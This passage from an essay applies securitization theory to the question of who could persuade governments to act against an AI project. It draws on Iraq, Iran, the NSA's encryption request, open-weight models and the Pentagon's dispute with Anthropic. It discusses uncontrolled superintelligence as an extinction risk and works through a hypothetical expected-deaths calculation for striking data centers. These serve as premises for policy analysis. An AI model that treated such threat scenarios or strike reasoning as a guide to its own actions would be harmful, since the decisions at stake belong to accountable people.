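In 2005, the political scientist Thierry Balzacq made the audience central to the theory. He called securitization a "situated interactive activity", which Baele and Thomson contrast with the original picture of leaders speaking and everyone else receiving the message. Balzacq argued that success depends on who the listeners are, what is happening around them and how much power the speaker has over them, so the same speech can have different results with different audiences. For example, a warning about extinction might alarm a conference of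 AI researchers, while a committee of generals would want to know what to target and how China would respond.

Balzacq's version can explain why securitization fails. If the right official only had to say the right words, a president could never lose the argument. But acceptance is hard to observe. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka (2016) complain in *'Securitization' revisited*, a review of the field, that the 1998 book requires only enough "resonance" to make emergency measures possible. One scholar who studied trafficking in Central Asia proposed treating a change in policy as the sign of acceptance. But policies change gradually, and inferring acceptance from policy makes it impossible to identify a government that acted without it.

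There may also be several audiences. Mark Salter, another critic, distinguished popular, elite, technocratic and scientific settings, each with its own expectations. Buzan and Wæver themselves, writing about global threats in 2009, thought the relevant audiences very difficult to identify. Rita Floyd rejects the idea that an audience has to sanction a securitization.

The most useful of these ideas for predicting whether a government will attack something is the enabling audience, which Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka define as the one that ultimately gives somebody the power to act. Wertman and Kaunert (2023) similarly distinguish a formal audience, which a state's rules identify, from a political audience, which matters because of how people perceive it. A constitution may name the formal audience, but identifying the political audience requires knowing whose opposition the leader fears.

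### Britain's vote on Iraq

Britain's decision to join the 2003 invasion of Iraq shows how far these audiences can differ. *Actor, audience(s) and emergency measures* (Roe, 2008) uses the case to distinguish two kinds of consent. The general public can give moral support by agreeing that an issue is a matter of security. Parliament gives formal support, which Roe considers more crucial, by approving the extraordinary means. He therefore divides securitization into a stage of identification, when people decide whether there is a threat, and a stage of mobilization, when they decide what may be done about it.

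On March 18, 2003, Prime Minister Tony Blair asked the House of Commons to approve the use of force. In his speech, *This is a tough choice, but it is also a stark one* (republished by the website LabourList in 2016), he said it was right for the House to "debate this issue and pass judgment". He asked MPs to choose between standing British troops down and holding to the course already set. With the troops in place and a deadline approaching, a vote against him would have been a public retreat. MPs approved the war by 412 votes to 149.

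The public was less willing. Strong (2012), in *More spinn'd against than spinning*, a doctoral thesis on the politics of the war, notes that more than a million people marched against it in London and that polls uniformly showed a majority opposed to using force. The British Foreign Policy Group's *Public Attitudes to UK Military Interventionism* (2020) describes the decision as contested but relatively popular at the time. The two accounts probably describe different moments, because support rose sharply once British troops were fighting. That support came after Blair had permission, so it did not help him get it.

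Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka read Roe's case as showing that Blair obtained Parliament's formal agreement without the public's moral support. This may slightly oversimplify the public's position. A MORI poll taken just before the vote found that 26 percent of people would support war if weapons inspectors had found no proof and the United Nations had not voted for it. With both proof and a UN vote, 74 percent would. About half the public, then, accepted that Iraqi weapons could justify a war but wanted someone other than Blair to confirm that they did. In Roe's terms, these people had mostly completed the first stage but not the second.

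Parliament's power in this case was more political than legal. A British prime minister can send troops to war without a vote, but Blair would have struggled to stay in office if he had lost one. In August 2013 MPs voted 285 to 272 against supporting strikes on Syria, and David Cameron dropped the plan although no law obliged him to.

American presidents face a weaker check. The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, yet presidents have ordered many limited strikes without asking it first, including those on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. A president could order an attack on a Chinese data center in the same way. The enabling audience might then be a dozen or so senior officials and officers. Congress would matter more if China retaliated and the administration needed money for a long war.

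The Iraq war also shows the risk of accepting a threat claim on evidence the audience cannot check. Blair relied on secret intelligence about chemical and biological weapons, but the invading armies found no stockpiles. John Chilcot's official inquiry concluded in 2016 that the government had presented the threat with unjustified certainty. The term "weapons of mass destruction" made this easier because it covers everything from a mustard gas shell to a hydrogen bomb. The subtitle of *WMD, WMD, WMD* calls this securitization "through ritualised incantation of ambiguous phrases". People who repeat such a phrase can come to share an alarm without agreeing on what the threat is. "AGI" and "the AI race" could easily be used the same way.

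### Who can speak about AI

A speaker on AI needs some combination of standing, evidence and the means to act, and hardly anyone has all of them.

| Speaker | Authority to name a threat | Access to secret evidence | Power to act against an AI project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of government | High, especially in a crisis | Gets it from intelligence agencies | Can order sabotage or a strike |
| Intelligence agency | High among officials, mixed among the public | Collects it | Can spy, sabotage under orders and put pressure on companies at home |
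| Legislature | High, though its members disagree in public | Some, through closed briefings | Can pass laws and fund or forbid military action, usually slowly |
| UN Security Council | Highest in international law | Depends on what its members share | Can authorize force unless a permanent member vetoes it |
| Scientists | High on technical questions | Little, unless they work for a company or government | None of their own |
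| AI companies | High on technical questions, but they have money at stake | Hold the evidence about their own models | Can stop their own projects but not a rival's |
| Campaigners | Low until they attract a following | Little, apart from leaks | None of their own |

A head of government is the strongest of these speakers but has to rely on others for the technical part of the argument. When a president declares that a Chinese system is about to become superintelligent, the claim can only be as reliable as the analysts and engineers behind it, and few voters could tell who was right if those experts disagreed.

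The Security Council has the broadest legal authority, since the UN Charter lets it decide what counts as a threat to peace. In 2014 it called an Ebola outbreak such a threat, so it could presumably do the same for an AI system. But the United States and China both have vetoes, so the Council will never authorize a strike on either of them.

The audience in Beijing would be harder to identify. Vuori has argued that the theory works in countries without competitive elections if scholars adapt their ideas of audience and extraordinary politics. He thinks leaders there also use security talk to protect their legitimacy. Claire Wilkinson, who studied Kyrgyzstan, objected that the theory treats European ideas about state and society as universal. A Chinese leader who wanted to sabotage an American AI project would not risk defeat in parliament, but he would still need the support of the senior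 party officials and commanders who would carry out the plan. Foreigners would learn little about his discussions with them.

AI companies know the most about their own systems, and they also gain from the fears they spread. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how they have used the idea of a contest with China. In January 2025, the day after Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". Wang's company, Scale AI, had received a $249 million Defense Department deal in 2022. In its comments on Trump's AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and asked for faster data center construction and looser copyright rules, among other things.

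In 2017, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". Altman had made a well-formed claim to the right audience, but the officials could compare it with their own evidence, which a legislator or newspaper reader would have found harder to do.

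Transformer acknowledges that some of these speakers believe what they say. Most of them also ask for money and exemptions from regulation, which are much easier to approve than an airstrike. A legislator who votes for a data center subsidy because of China has accepted only a small part of what she would have to accept to support bombing a Chinese data center.

### Experts without the means

Scientists and campaigners have the opposite problem from Blair. They may persuade a large part of the public that a threat exists, which completes Roe's first stage, but they can't begin the second by themselves. An expert who says that a training run could kill everyone has made a securitizing move, but someone else has to send the inspectors, cut off the electricity or order the strike.

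Experts can get around this by taking a government job. Transformer, drawing on a report in WIRED, traces the October 2022 controls on advanced chip sales to China back to several people who had moved between a Georgetown University research center and the White House science office. One of them, Jason Matheny, had earlier studied existential risk at Oxford, and as an official he could help restrict a country's supply of chips. But the controls were aimed at China, not at a danger to all of humanity. A government office gives an expert the government's existing powers, which are mostly meant to protect one state from others.

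Some of the AI industry's safety staff resigned in 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported a surge of public attention to AI risk. It also reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 percent, although he judged current models to be low-risk.

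David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October. According to Digital Market Reports, he called the company's culture "broken", and OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. On October 8 the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded employees to leave the leading AI companies.

A resignation helps a securitizing move because the speaker gives something up. Austin wanted participants in a speech act to mean what they say, and someone who leaves a well-paid job over a danger probably does. But resigning also takes away much of the speaker's power. Coxon and Robinson could no longer see the latest test results or object to a release in a meeting, and their knowledge of their employers would soon be out of date. Hubinger kept his access, but skeptics can discount what he says because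 of who pays him. His estimate also shows that an expert can describe a threat to everyone's survival without asking for emergency measures. If current models are low-risk, the point of no return is in the future, and a politician can reasonably put off the decision.

Coxon and Robinson's warnings reached the public, which can worry and vote, while Bengio spoke to a smaller audience that could act immediately. If enough researchers resigned together, a company might have to slow down without any government declaration. Two prominent departures were far too few to force that. The companies had to defend themselves publicly, but they kept building and testing stronger models. The next serious attempt to restrain their research came from an agency with secret evidence and power over them.

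### The NSA and the encryption research

The National Security Agency (NSA) breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. Banks and websites rely on encryption that is safe only because certain mathematical problems take too long to solve. In 2026 AI systems began to make progress on some of those problems.

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government privately about their research on breaking encryption, in talks that had been going on since the summer. They had not broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China would steal it. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes a New York Times account,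 based on unnamed sources, in which the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop and to leave any further research to a small team that would coordinate with the agency.

The public warning was milder. On December 2 the NSA told operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. In the notice, quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), the agency wrote that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some systems in use, and it referred to "a significant threat". *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reported the same day that officials saw no immediate danger. Eight technology companies supported the advice. Matthew Prince, chief executive of one of them, Cloudflare, had attended a secret briefing. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security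 to 2027* (Ma, 2026) quotes his message to those who had not: "Yes, it's a big deal. No, we can't give you all the details yet."

Three days later the two companies issued a joint statement, which Anthropic (2026) published. They confirmed that researchers at both companies had separately found weaknesses and reported them to the government. The companies had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks. They planned to move their own systems to the new encryption by the middle of 2027 instead of several years later. They did not announce a pause, and they endorsed cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. The White House circulated the statement approvingly. On December 8, Barrett (2026) reported in *NSA says it isn't slowing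 AI* that the agency was disputing reports that it had asked for a pause.

If the press accounts are right, the NSA made two different securitizing moves. In public it named a threat to the nation's secrets and asked people to upgrade their software, which is barely an extraordinary measure. In private it called a line of research dangerous and asked the companies to stop it. The companies were the enabling audience for that request because only they could carry it out. They seem to have accepted that the research was dangerous but agreed to only some of the remedy. VandeHei could not establish whether all of them had paused, so outsiders cannot tell whether the private move succeeded.

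The companies were not entirely free to refuse. VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. A request is harder to refuse when it comes from someone who may soon decide whether your next product can go on sale. The review of models is a good example of what Baele and Thomson describe as a branch of research on security practices that take effect without any securitizing speech, such as shared databases and border fences. A theory based on public declarations would not account for this review, which may have stopped more AI models than all the speeches about extinction.

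Secrecy was easier to justify here than over Iraq, because publishing an attack on an encryption method would let mathematicians check it but would also give it to criminals. The public therefore had to trust the speakers, and it helped that companies with a commercial interest in their research confirmed the weaknesses. A claim that a foreign system was about to become superintelligent would have no comparable proof, because the rival would hold most of the evidence and would deny the claim.

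The request was also very modest compared with a strike. The NSA asked domestic companies that had come forward voluntarily, about a specific result, to stop one kind of work. Even then, the companies apparently did not clearly agree.

### Worry and consent

Polls show a good deal of unease about AI. The Pew Research Center found in June 2025 that 50 percent of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37 percent in 2021. In October 2026 the polling center AP-NORC published a survey under the headline "Most adults think AI is developing too fast".

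These answers bear only on Roe's first stage, and they are limited evidence even for that. A person can be concerned about AI because of her job, her children's homework or fake videos of politicians, none of which has much to do with human survival. Someone who thinks AI is developing too fast may want stricter rules for OpenAI and have no opinion about a laboratory in China. Neither question mentions force. To find out whether people would consent to a strike, a pollster would have to ask about a particular target, the evidence against it, the likely deaths and the chance of retaliation.

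People who accept that a threat is serious can still reject an attack on it. Americans have long told pollsters that an Iranian nuclear weapon would be a grave danger to the United States. But when the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, a CNN poll taken within days found that 56 percent of Americans disapproved of the strikes. A strike on a Chinese AI project would probably be harder to justify to the public, because China can retaliate with nuclear weapons and the danger from the project is less familiar.

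A leader can order a strike despite public opposition. Trump attacked Iran without majority support, and Blair went to war after a million people had marched against it. Public opinion constrains a leader mainly through the people who can stop him, such as legislators who fear losing their seats. If a president needs only a few officials to agree, voters may not learn of the decision until after the strike.

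Opinion can also change quickly when events give people a reason. The MORI figures from 2003 suggest that many people would accept force if a body they trusted confirmed the danger. No such body exists for AI. International inspectors can measure uranium enrichment, but there is no agreed test for whether a model is about to become uncontrollable. Until there is one, a government that wants to strike will have to ask the public to take its word about the danger, and after Iraq many people will refuse.

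### Those who are not heard

In 2000 Lene Hansen, a Danish scholar of international relations, challenged an assumption the argument has made so far, that anyone with a security problem can describe it. Her main example was honor killing in Pakistan, where a woman whose relatives accuse her of disgracing the family may put herself in greater danger by asking for protection. Her survival is clearly threatened, but she makes no securitizing move because doing so could get her killed. A researcher who looks for security problems by listening to speeches will not find hers. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka credit Hansen with showing that silencing can do more than words to keep people insecure.

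Sarah Bertrand extended the argument to world politics in *Can the subaltern securitize?* (2018). The title adapts that of an essay by the literary theorist Gayatri Spivak, and "subaltern" refers to people whom those in power do not hear. Bertrand distinguishes three ways they go unheard. Some cannot speak at all, some speak but their listeners do not grasp what they are doing, and some have a grievance that the accepted language of security cannot express. More powerful speakers then claim to speak for them. In a passage that Baele and Thomson quote, Bertrand calls securitization theory "complicit" in this because it studies the claims that get a hearing. Claudia Aradau, another critical scholar, disputes the charge. She argues that researchers can also study what governments do to people who never get to speak, as work on borders and databases already does, although this means giving up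 the idea that security begins with a speech.

Most countries have no company that can build the most advanced AI systems. An uncontrolled superintelligence would harm them as much as it would the United States or China, and they would also suffer much of the fallout of a war to prevent one. But they are rarely the securitizing actor, and no great power needs their consent. Their position resembles Hansen's example in one respect, since a government that rents its computing power and AI models from American companies may hesitate to call an American project a threat to its survival for fear of losing access to hospital software or chips.

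The encryption episode shows how such a government can be unable to speak. Banks worldwide use the vulnerable methods. The companies told the American government, and by December British officials knew enough to confirm the discovery. Most other governments presumably learned of it only when the public did, without the details, so for months they could not have warned their own banks.

Those who do speak up may still not be heard. The United States tested 67 nuclear weapons in the Marshall Islands between 1946 and 1958, and in 2014 the islands took Britain, India and Pakistan to the International Court of Justice for failing to negotiate disarmament. The Marshall Islands had already spoken at a public conference about the nuclear powers' failure to disarm, but the court dismissed the case against Britain by its president's casting vote. It held that the two countries had no legal dispute,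 because Britain could not have known from the islands' earlier statements that they were accusing it of breaking the law.

Bertrand's third kind of silence may be the most important for AI. In Washington, an "existential" threat usually means human extinction or China winning. A small country might instead fear that its courts, banks and ministries will come to depend on foreign models whose owners can change or withdraw them. Under the 1998 book's definition, this could be an existential threat, since a state can end by losing the power to govern itself. But if a minister raised it abroad, other governments would probably treat it as a matter of trade policy or development aid.

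These states can still act together. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, and it came into force in 2021 with no nuclear-armed members. A similar majority could declare the race to superintelligence a threat to everyone. That would give campaigners an official statement to cite and might embarrass governments that care about their reputation abroad. The declaration would not let the states behind it inspect a data center in Texas or stop one rival from bombing another's data centers.

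## Against whom the claim can succeed

An audience with the power to act may still reject the claim that a project is a threat, depending on whose project it is. Britain has enough nuclear warheads to destroy every large American city, yet no American president has asked Congress to treat them as a threat. Jarrod Hayes, a political scientist who studies how identity affects security policy, uses this example in an interview with Granden and McDermott, *A Q&A with Jarrod Hayes on his book Constructing National Security*. He says people consider what the owner intends to do with a weapon as well as the weapon itself, and because they can't observe intentions in advance, they rely on what they think the owner is like.

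### India's bomb and Iran's program

When India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, the United States barely reacted. Iran is not known to have built a bomb, but American governments have for decades presented its nuclear program as a grave danger, and in June 2025 the United States bombed it. Hayes compared the American responses in a 2009 article and developed the underlying theory in *Constructing National Security* (2013), using American relations with India and China.

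Hayes argues that citizens of a democracy share an identity built on norms such as compromise, openness, the rule of law and settling disputes without violence, and expect other democracies to follow the same norms. A politician who wants to present a fellow democracy as an existential threat has to overcome that expectation, but can say of a dictatorship that its rulers do not follow these norms. Hayes calls the resulting limits a "security space", in which some securitizing moves are easy and others close to impossible.

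His book includes an example of each. During the 1971 war that created Bangladesh, President Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger played down India's democracy and described the country as a Soviet client, but the public did not adopt this view. In 1996, when China threatened Taiwan during the island's first democratic presidential election, Congress and public opinion pushed a reluctant President Clinton into a show of force. Lawson, Gill and colleagues (2017), in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 20*, a set of reviews with a reply by Hayes, point out that both presidents sent aircraft carriers, so the two cases ended in much the same way. Hayes also admits that direct evidence of what the public thought in 1971 is sparse. His theory may be better at explaining what voters will accept than what a president will do.

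India and Iran also differ in more than their form of government. Iranian revolutionaries held American diplomats hostage for 444 days, while India's main rivals were Pakistan and China. When George W. Bush agreed to nuclear cooperation with India in 2005, he spoke of shared democracy, but a critic at the Independent Institute thought he mainly wanted a counterweight to China. Pakistan fits Hayes's argument poorly. It developed much of its bomb under a military ruler in the 1980s, when Washington needed its help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan and was slow to punish it. Its usefulness seems to have protected it for a while, though it was not a democracy.

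Rathbun, Parker and Pomeroy (2024) offer a less flattering explanation in *Separate but Unequal*, arguing that ethnocentrism and race account for what looks like a democratic peace in public opinion. When a reader asked Hayes about whiteness, he said he had seen no sign of racial identities in his cases, but allowed that they might work in subtler ways. All these explanations imply that a government's reputation and friendships, as well as its chips, will affect whether others act against its AI project.

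A country's reputation as a democracy can change, and politicians argue about it. As a senator, Joe Biden stressed Iran's democratic features to counter the Bush administration's case against it. Clinton and Bush both defended engagement with China by saying that it would become more democratic. Hayes describes this as borrowing from a future democracy to calm present fears. Hayes told KGOU (2015) that sharing capitalism with China did not have the same effect on Americans as sharing democracy with India, because economic competitors can put each other out of business permanently, while a party that loses an election can come back.

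In the roundtable, Wæver limits the theory further by pointing out that Hayes studied situations that might have led to war, while democracies often treat one another as threats in disputes short of war. In October 2016, for example, Hungary's government held a referendum to oppose a European Union decision on refugees and presented the EU's demands as a danger to the nation. The United States is therefore unlikely to attack an AI project in a friendly democracy, but it could still cut off the project's supply of American chips.

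Judging an AI project by its owner makes sense if the fear is that the owner will use AI to dominate others, but much less sense if the fear is that nobody can control the AI. In that case a British superintelligence would be as deadly as an Iranian one, and voters would be wrong to relax because the British are friends. Anyone who wants to protect humanity from uncontrolled AI has to persuade the audience to stop judging projects by their owners, a habit that serves it fairly well with other weapons.

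### How Iran reached the top of Israel's agenda

Israeli leaders began calling the Iranian nuclear program an existential threat in the 1990s, and most of their public came to agree. Amir Lupovici's *Securitization climax* (2016) examines why Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu tried so hard between 2009 and 2013, especially in 2012, to persuade people of something they already believed. Lupovici argues that Netanyahu wanted stronger measures. Consent to one set of extraordinary measures does not automatically cover the next, so a speaker who wants to escalate has to present the old threat as having reached a new peak, which Lupovici calls a securitization climax.

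By September 2012, Israel was widely understood to be sabotaging Iranian facilities and assassinating nuclear scientists. That month, Netanyahu held up a drawing of a bomb at the United Nations and drew a red line near the top. The line represented an amount of medium-enriched uranium, which international inspectors could measure. Iran's stock stayed below that amount over the next year, though nobody outside Tehran can be sure the speech was the reason.

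Israel did not openly attack Iran's nuclear program until June 2025. In 2012, several of its own security chiefs had opposed a strike, and the Obama administration wanted more time for sanctions and diplomacy. The Israeli public's belief in the threat was therefore not enough, because Netanyahu also needed the consent of people who shared his fear but disagreed about how to respond. In his review of Hayes, Wæver explains that this can happen because an audience has to accept the referent object, threat and measures as a package and can refuse one part.

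The American argument over the 2015 Iran nuclear deal followed the same pattern. Dieudonné's *When securitisation fails and succeeds at the same time* finds that the deal's supporters and opponents relied on the same account of the Iranian threat. Supporters called the agreement a peace initiative, while opponents called it a historic blunder. Established pro-Israel organizations lost some of their influence over the choice of response because other groups challenged them. A government can thus persuade others that a rival's AI project is a mortal danger and still end up with an inspection agreement instead of the strike it wanted.

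A state can also attack without any public argument. In September 2007 Israeli jets destroyed a reactor that Syria was secretly building with North Korean help. Israel said nothing officially until 2018, and Syria denied that the building had been a reactor. The silence made it easier for Syria's president not to retaliate. Netanyahu's speeches were suited to building support for a long campaign against Iran, while secrecy suited a single raid on a neighbor that could do little in response.

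### Five tests for a target

The nuclear cases suggest five questions about any AI project that a government might want to stop. What does the audience think of the owner? Can outsiders see the project and tell what it is for? How badly could the owner hurt an attacker? Which measures would work? Whose consent does the speaker need?

A secret project is harder to attack, but it may be easier to fear, because outsiders have no experience of it to weigh against an alarming story. *High vs. Low AGI* predicts that governments will fight over which AI counts as a security matter, with some trying to move commercial AI into that category and others, such as European governments whose companies trade with China, trying to keep it out.

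Even when observers can see a data center, they cannot tell what it is used for, a problem Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe discuss in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. Nuclear technology has distinctive facilities, but civilian and military AI often use the same software on the same machines, so an inspector would have to see many secrets to tell them apart.

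The threat of retaliation deters some attacks much more than others. James Fearon argues in the same volume that AGI will probably not enable any country to disarm a well-prepared nuclear rival, so a secure arsenal should still protect a country from invasion. Karl Mueller adds that hacking, sabotage and assassination may be hard to trace, and a victim cannot credibly threaten to punish an attacker it cannot identify.

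| Speaker and target | Image of the owner | Visibility of the project | Power to retaliate | Available measures | Consent needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States against China | An authoritarian rival | Buildings visible, progress partly hidden | Nuclear, cyber and economic | Chip controls, hacking, sabotage; strikes only at enormous risk | The president and senior officials; Congress if war follows |
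| China against the United States | A rival that wants to hold China back | Sites and products well advertised, unreleased models hidden | Nuclear, cyber and economic | Hacking, theft of models, limits on mineral exports, sabotage | Senior party leaders and commanders |
| Great power against a weaker state | Depends on alliances and past quarrels | A few large sites that need imported chips | Limited, unless a stronger ally steps in | Everything up to strikes | The leader, and sometimes an ally |
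| Coalition against a state outside its ban | A defiant outsider, "rogue" to the members | High if the members control the chip supply | Depends on whether it has nuclear weapons | Embargo, sanctions, sabotage, strikes | The coalition's leading members |
| Government against a company at home | Familiar, and often a source of national pride | High, because officials can demand records | Lawsuits, lobbying, moving abroad | Testing rules, lost contracts, a shutdown order | Courts, the legislature, sometimes the company |

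An American speaker can easily present a Chinese project as a threat. In April 2026, Mahmood (2026) of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, testified to a House committee that China was acquiring American AI and turning it to the Communist Party's "authoritarian ends". This argument is about who owns the AI, so it would apply however capable the model was. But China's nuclear weapons sharply limit what an audience persuaded by the argument can do. That audience is most likely to consent to measures Washington already uses, such as chip controls, and to hacking that Washington can deny.

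A speaker in China would face fewer doubts about the project's American owner. Hayes expects authoritarian leaders to answer mainly to a policymaking elite, and that elite has no democratic fellow feeling for Americans to overcome. *High vs. Low AGI* notes that Chinese scholars already describe American AGI programs as instruments of "technological hegemony". China can also locate its targets more easily, since American companies announce their largest data centers to impress investors. It must still consider American retaliation, so its most likely measures are also covert, and it may prefer stealing a rival's model to destroying one.

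A weaker state is the most exposed, as Syria was. It has only a few sites, it buys its chips abroad, and the attacker can survive any retaliation. A coalition enforcing a ban can also monitor the chip supply jointly, which makes a large cluster outside the ban stand out, and can treat a refusal to join as evidence of bad intentions. If the outsider has nuclear weapons, however, the coalition faces nearly the same limits as a single great power does against China.

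### One cluster, three owners

Suppose someone builds a cluster of 200,000 advanced chips and starts training a model that could automate AI research. American analysts estimate a half percent chance that the training run will kill everyone. The president believes them and wants to stop it. We can vary who owns the cluster while keeping the chips, code and danger the same.

If the owner is an American company, a telephone call from the president might secure a delay. The president could also order more testing, threaten federal contracts or go to court, but nobody would suggest a missile strike. A public claim that the company endangered human survival would meet resistance from its investors, its customers and the state where the cluster stands, and somebody would immediately warn that a delay helps China. The claim would probably succeed in part, and the company would do extra tests or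 postpone the training run by some weeks.

If China owns the cluster, most of the president's audience would quickly accept the claim that it is a threat, perhaps before seeing the evidence. The United States would then tighten chip controls, spy more, and possibly try to corrupt the training run. Congress might also pay for a larger American cluster, which would create a second dangerous project. A proposal to bomb the site would probably fail once advisers described how China might respond.

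The outcome for a mid-sized state without nuclear weapons depends on which state it is. Canada would get a private warning and a threat to its chip supply, and would probably comply without anyone calling it an enemy. A country with Iran's reputation would face sabotage first and then perhaps an airstrike. A request for force would be more likely to succeed against such a country than in any other case.

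Prejudice against the owner explains only part of this. The simple calculation used earlier for rogue data centers also assumed a half percent chance of extinction, and it allowed a strike only if the chance of starting a war that killed half of humanity was below 1 percent. The same limit would apply to China here. Suppose a war with the mid-sized state would kill 800,000 people, about one in ten thousand people worldwide. Even if that war were certain, the expected deaths would be one-fiftieth of those from the training run, so a planner with no bias would strike the mid-sized state and spare China.

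The calculation depends on the analysts' half-percent estimate of the chance of extinction. If the true chance were one in 20,000, a strike certain to start the smaller war would kill about twice as many people as it could be expected to save. A president has less reason to check the estimate when the target cannot hit back, because a mistake would mostly harm people in another country.

### Models that anyone can download

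Each of those owners has a building that someone can find. A developer could instead divide a training run among many sites. If an intelligence agency has an 80 percent chance of finding each of ten sites, and the chances are independent, it will find all ten only about 11 percent of the time. It might not need to find them all, since losing most of the chips would still slow the work badly. But destroying most copies of a finished model would not stop its use, because anyone with a surviving copy of the weights and enough chips could still run it.

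Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba publish the weights of many of their models, and American companies have built products on them. In April 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, began investigating Airbnb and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They accused the companies of endangering critical infrastructure by using "Chinese Communist AI models" (*Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere*, 2026). In July they also wrote to the delivery company DoorDash, conceding in the letter that American firms may choose the models because they are capable, cheaper and easier to customize (*House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI*, 2026).

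The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026) describes the inquiry as covering national security, cybersecurity and economic security. The inquiry covers American companies that build the models into consumer platforms, business software and systems with access to sensitive commercial or personal information.

The remedies are much milder than the language. Congress could bar the models from federal contracts and sensitive infrastructure, or pay for American open models to replace them. It could not destroy them, because copies are on computers all over the world, many of them in American offices. Any measures would therefore burden American users, who have done nothing hostile and like the product. *High vs. Low AGI* predicts this difficulty, arguing that direct experience makes people resist claims of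 an abstract threat. The chairs can point to an owner people distrust, but programmers who use the model every day mostly notice that it lowers their bills.

The investigation concerns security risks more ordinary than extinction, and these models are not superintelligent. If a developer published the weights of a model that could threaten everyone, a strike on the developer's data center would come too late. Governments would have to control the chips and cloud services that could run the model, including their own citizens' machines. Publication could not be undone, so the securitizing move would have to succeed beforehand, when the evidence was weaker and the model had done no harm.

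### A security risk at home

After signing a $200 million contract in July 2025, Anthropic and the US Defense Department quarreled over how the military could use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic wanted assurances that the department would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States, while the department wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. When the talks failed, the department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that someone could use to sabotage or subvert government systems.

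Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two legal bases. On August 27, 2026, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for the company and called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The department could stop buying Claude, but it could not cut the company off from other federal agencies and from unrelated business with military contractors over a contract dispute (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

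On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the department's other designation two to one, finding "ample support" for the label (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had sufficient grounds to see a national security risk in keeping Claude in its systems. The ruling covers the military's use of Claude and contractors' use of it in department work. Anthropic disagreed and said it was considering a further appeal.

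The government wanted fewer limits on Claude and objected to a supplier that insisted on keeping some. It was not claiming that the model might escape and kill people. A customer can reasonably worry that a company will refuse a use the military considers essential, and the appeals court's majority accepted that the risk was real. But a company that refused nothing could have built an equally capable model without getting the label. Officials were judging the owner's reliability as well as the model, both at home and abroad.

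The label also did not determine how the rest of the government would treat the company. During the same months, according to press accounts, Anthropic was telling the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, about weaknesses in encryption. A single department can treat a developer as both a risk and a partner, but it would find this very hard to do with a foreign laboratory that officials had called a mortal threat.

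Anthropic could make the government defend its claim in court, where the judges disagreed. The owner of a foreign data center gets no such hearing before a strike. An American president who wanted to shut down an AI project for the sake of humanity would have far more measures available against a domestic project than against China, but would also have to give far better reasons for using them.

### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

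*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. These works often note that AI differs from nuclear technology in that it has many ordinary uses, private companies lead its development, and governments do not share a view of its dangers as they did after the bombing of Hiroshima. Several of these differences are relevant to who can become a target.

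A nuclear weapon does nothing until its owner decides to use it, so it makes sense to worry about the owner's intentions. An uncontrolled AI would act without such a decision. AI also has no counterpart to the uranium in Netanyahu's drawing of a bomb. Inspectors can weigh uranium, but counting chips gives only a rough idea of what a model can do, and chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive. Hatz reports that one researcher is more hopeful and thinks inspectors could manage if treaties focused on hardware and governments developed the methods in time.

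Bombing a data center is also less final than bombing a hall of centrifuges, which take years to replace. It destroys expensive chips, but the model's weights may survive elsewhere, and they can be published, which has no real equivalent in nuclear technology.

Nuclear weapons deter attacks on the country that has them. North Korea became much harder to attack once it had them, while Iran remained vulnerable without them. An unfinished AI gives no such protection, so a country that wants to build one without being attacked needs some other means of retaliation first. A ban enforced by airstrikes might therefore encourage a determined country that hasn't joined it to acquire nuclear weapons before building a large data center.

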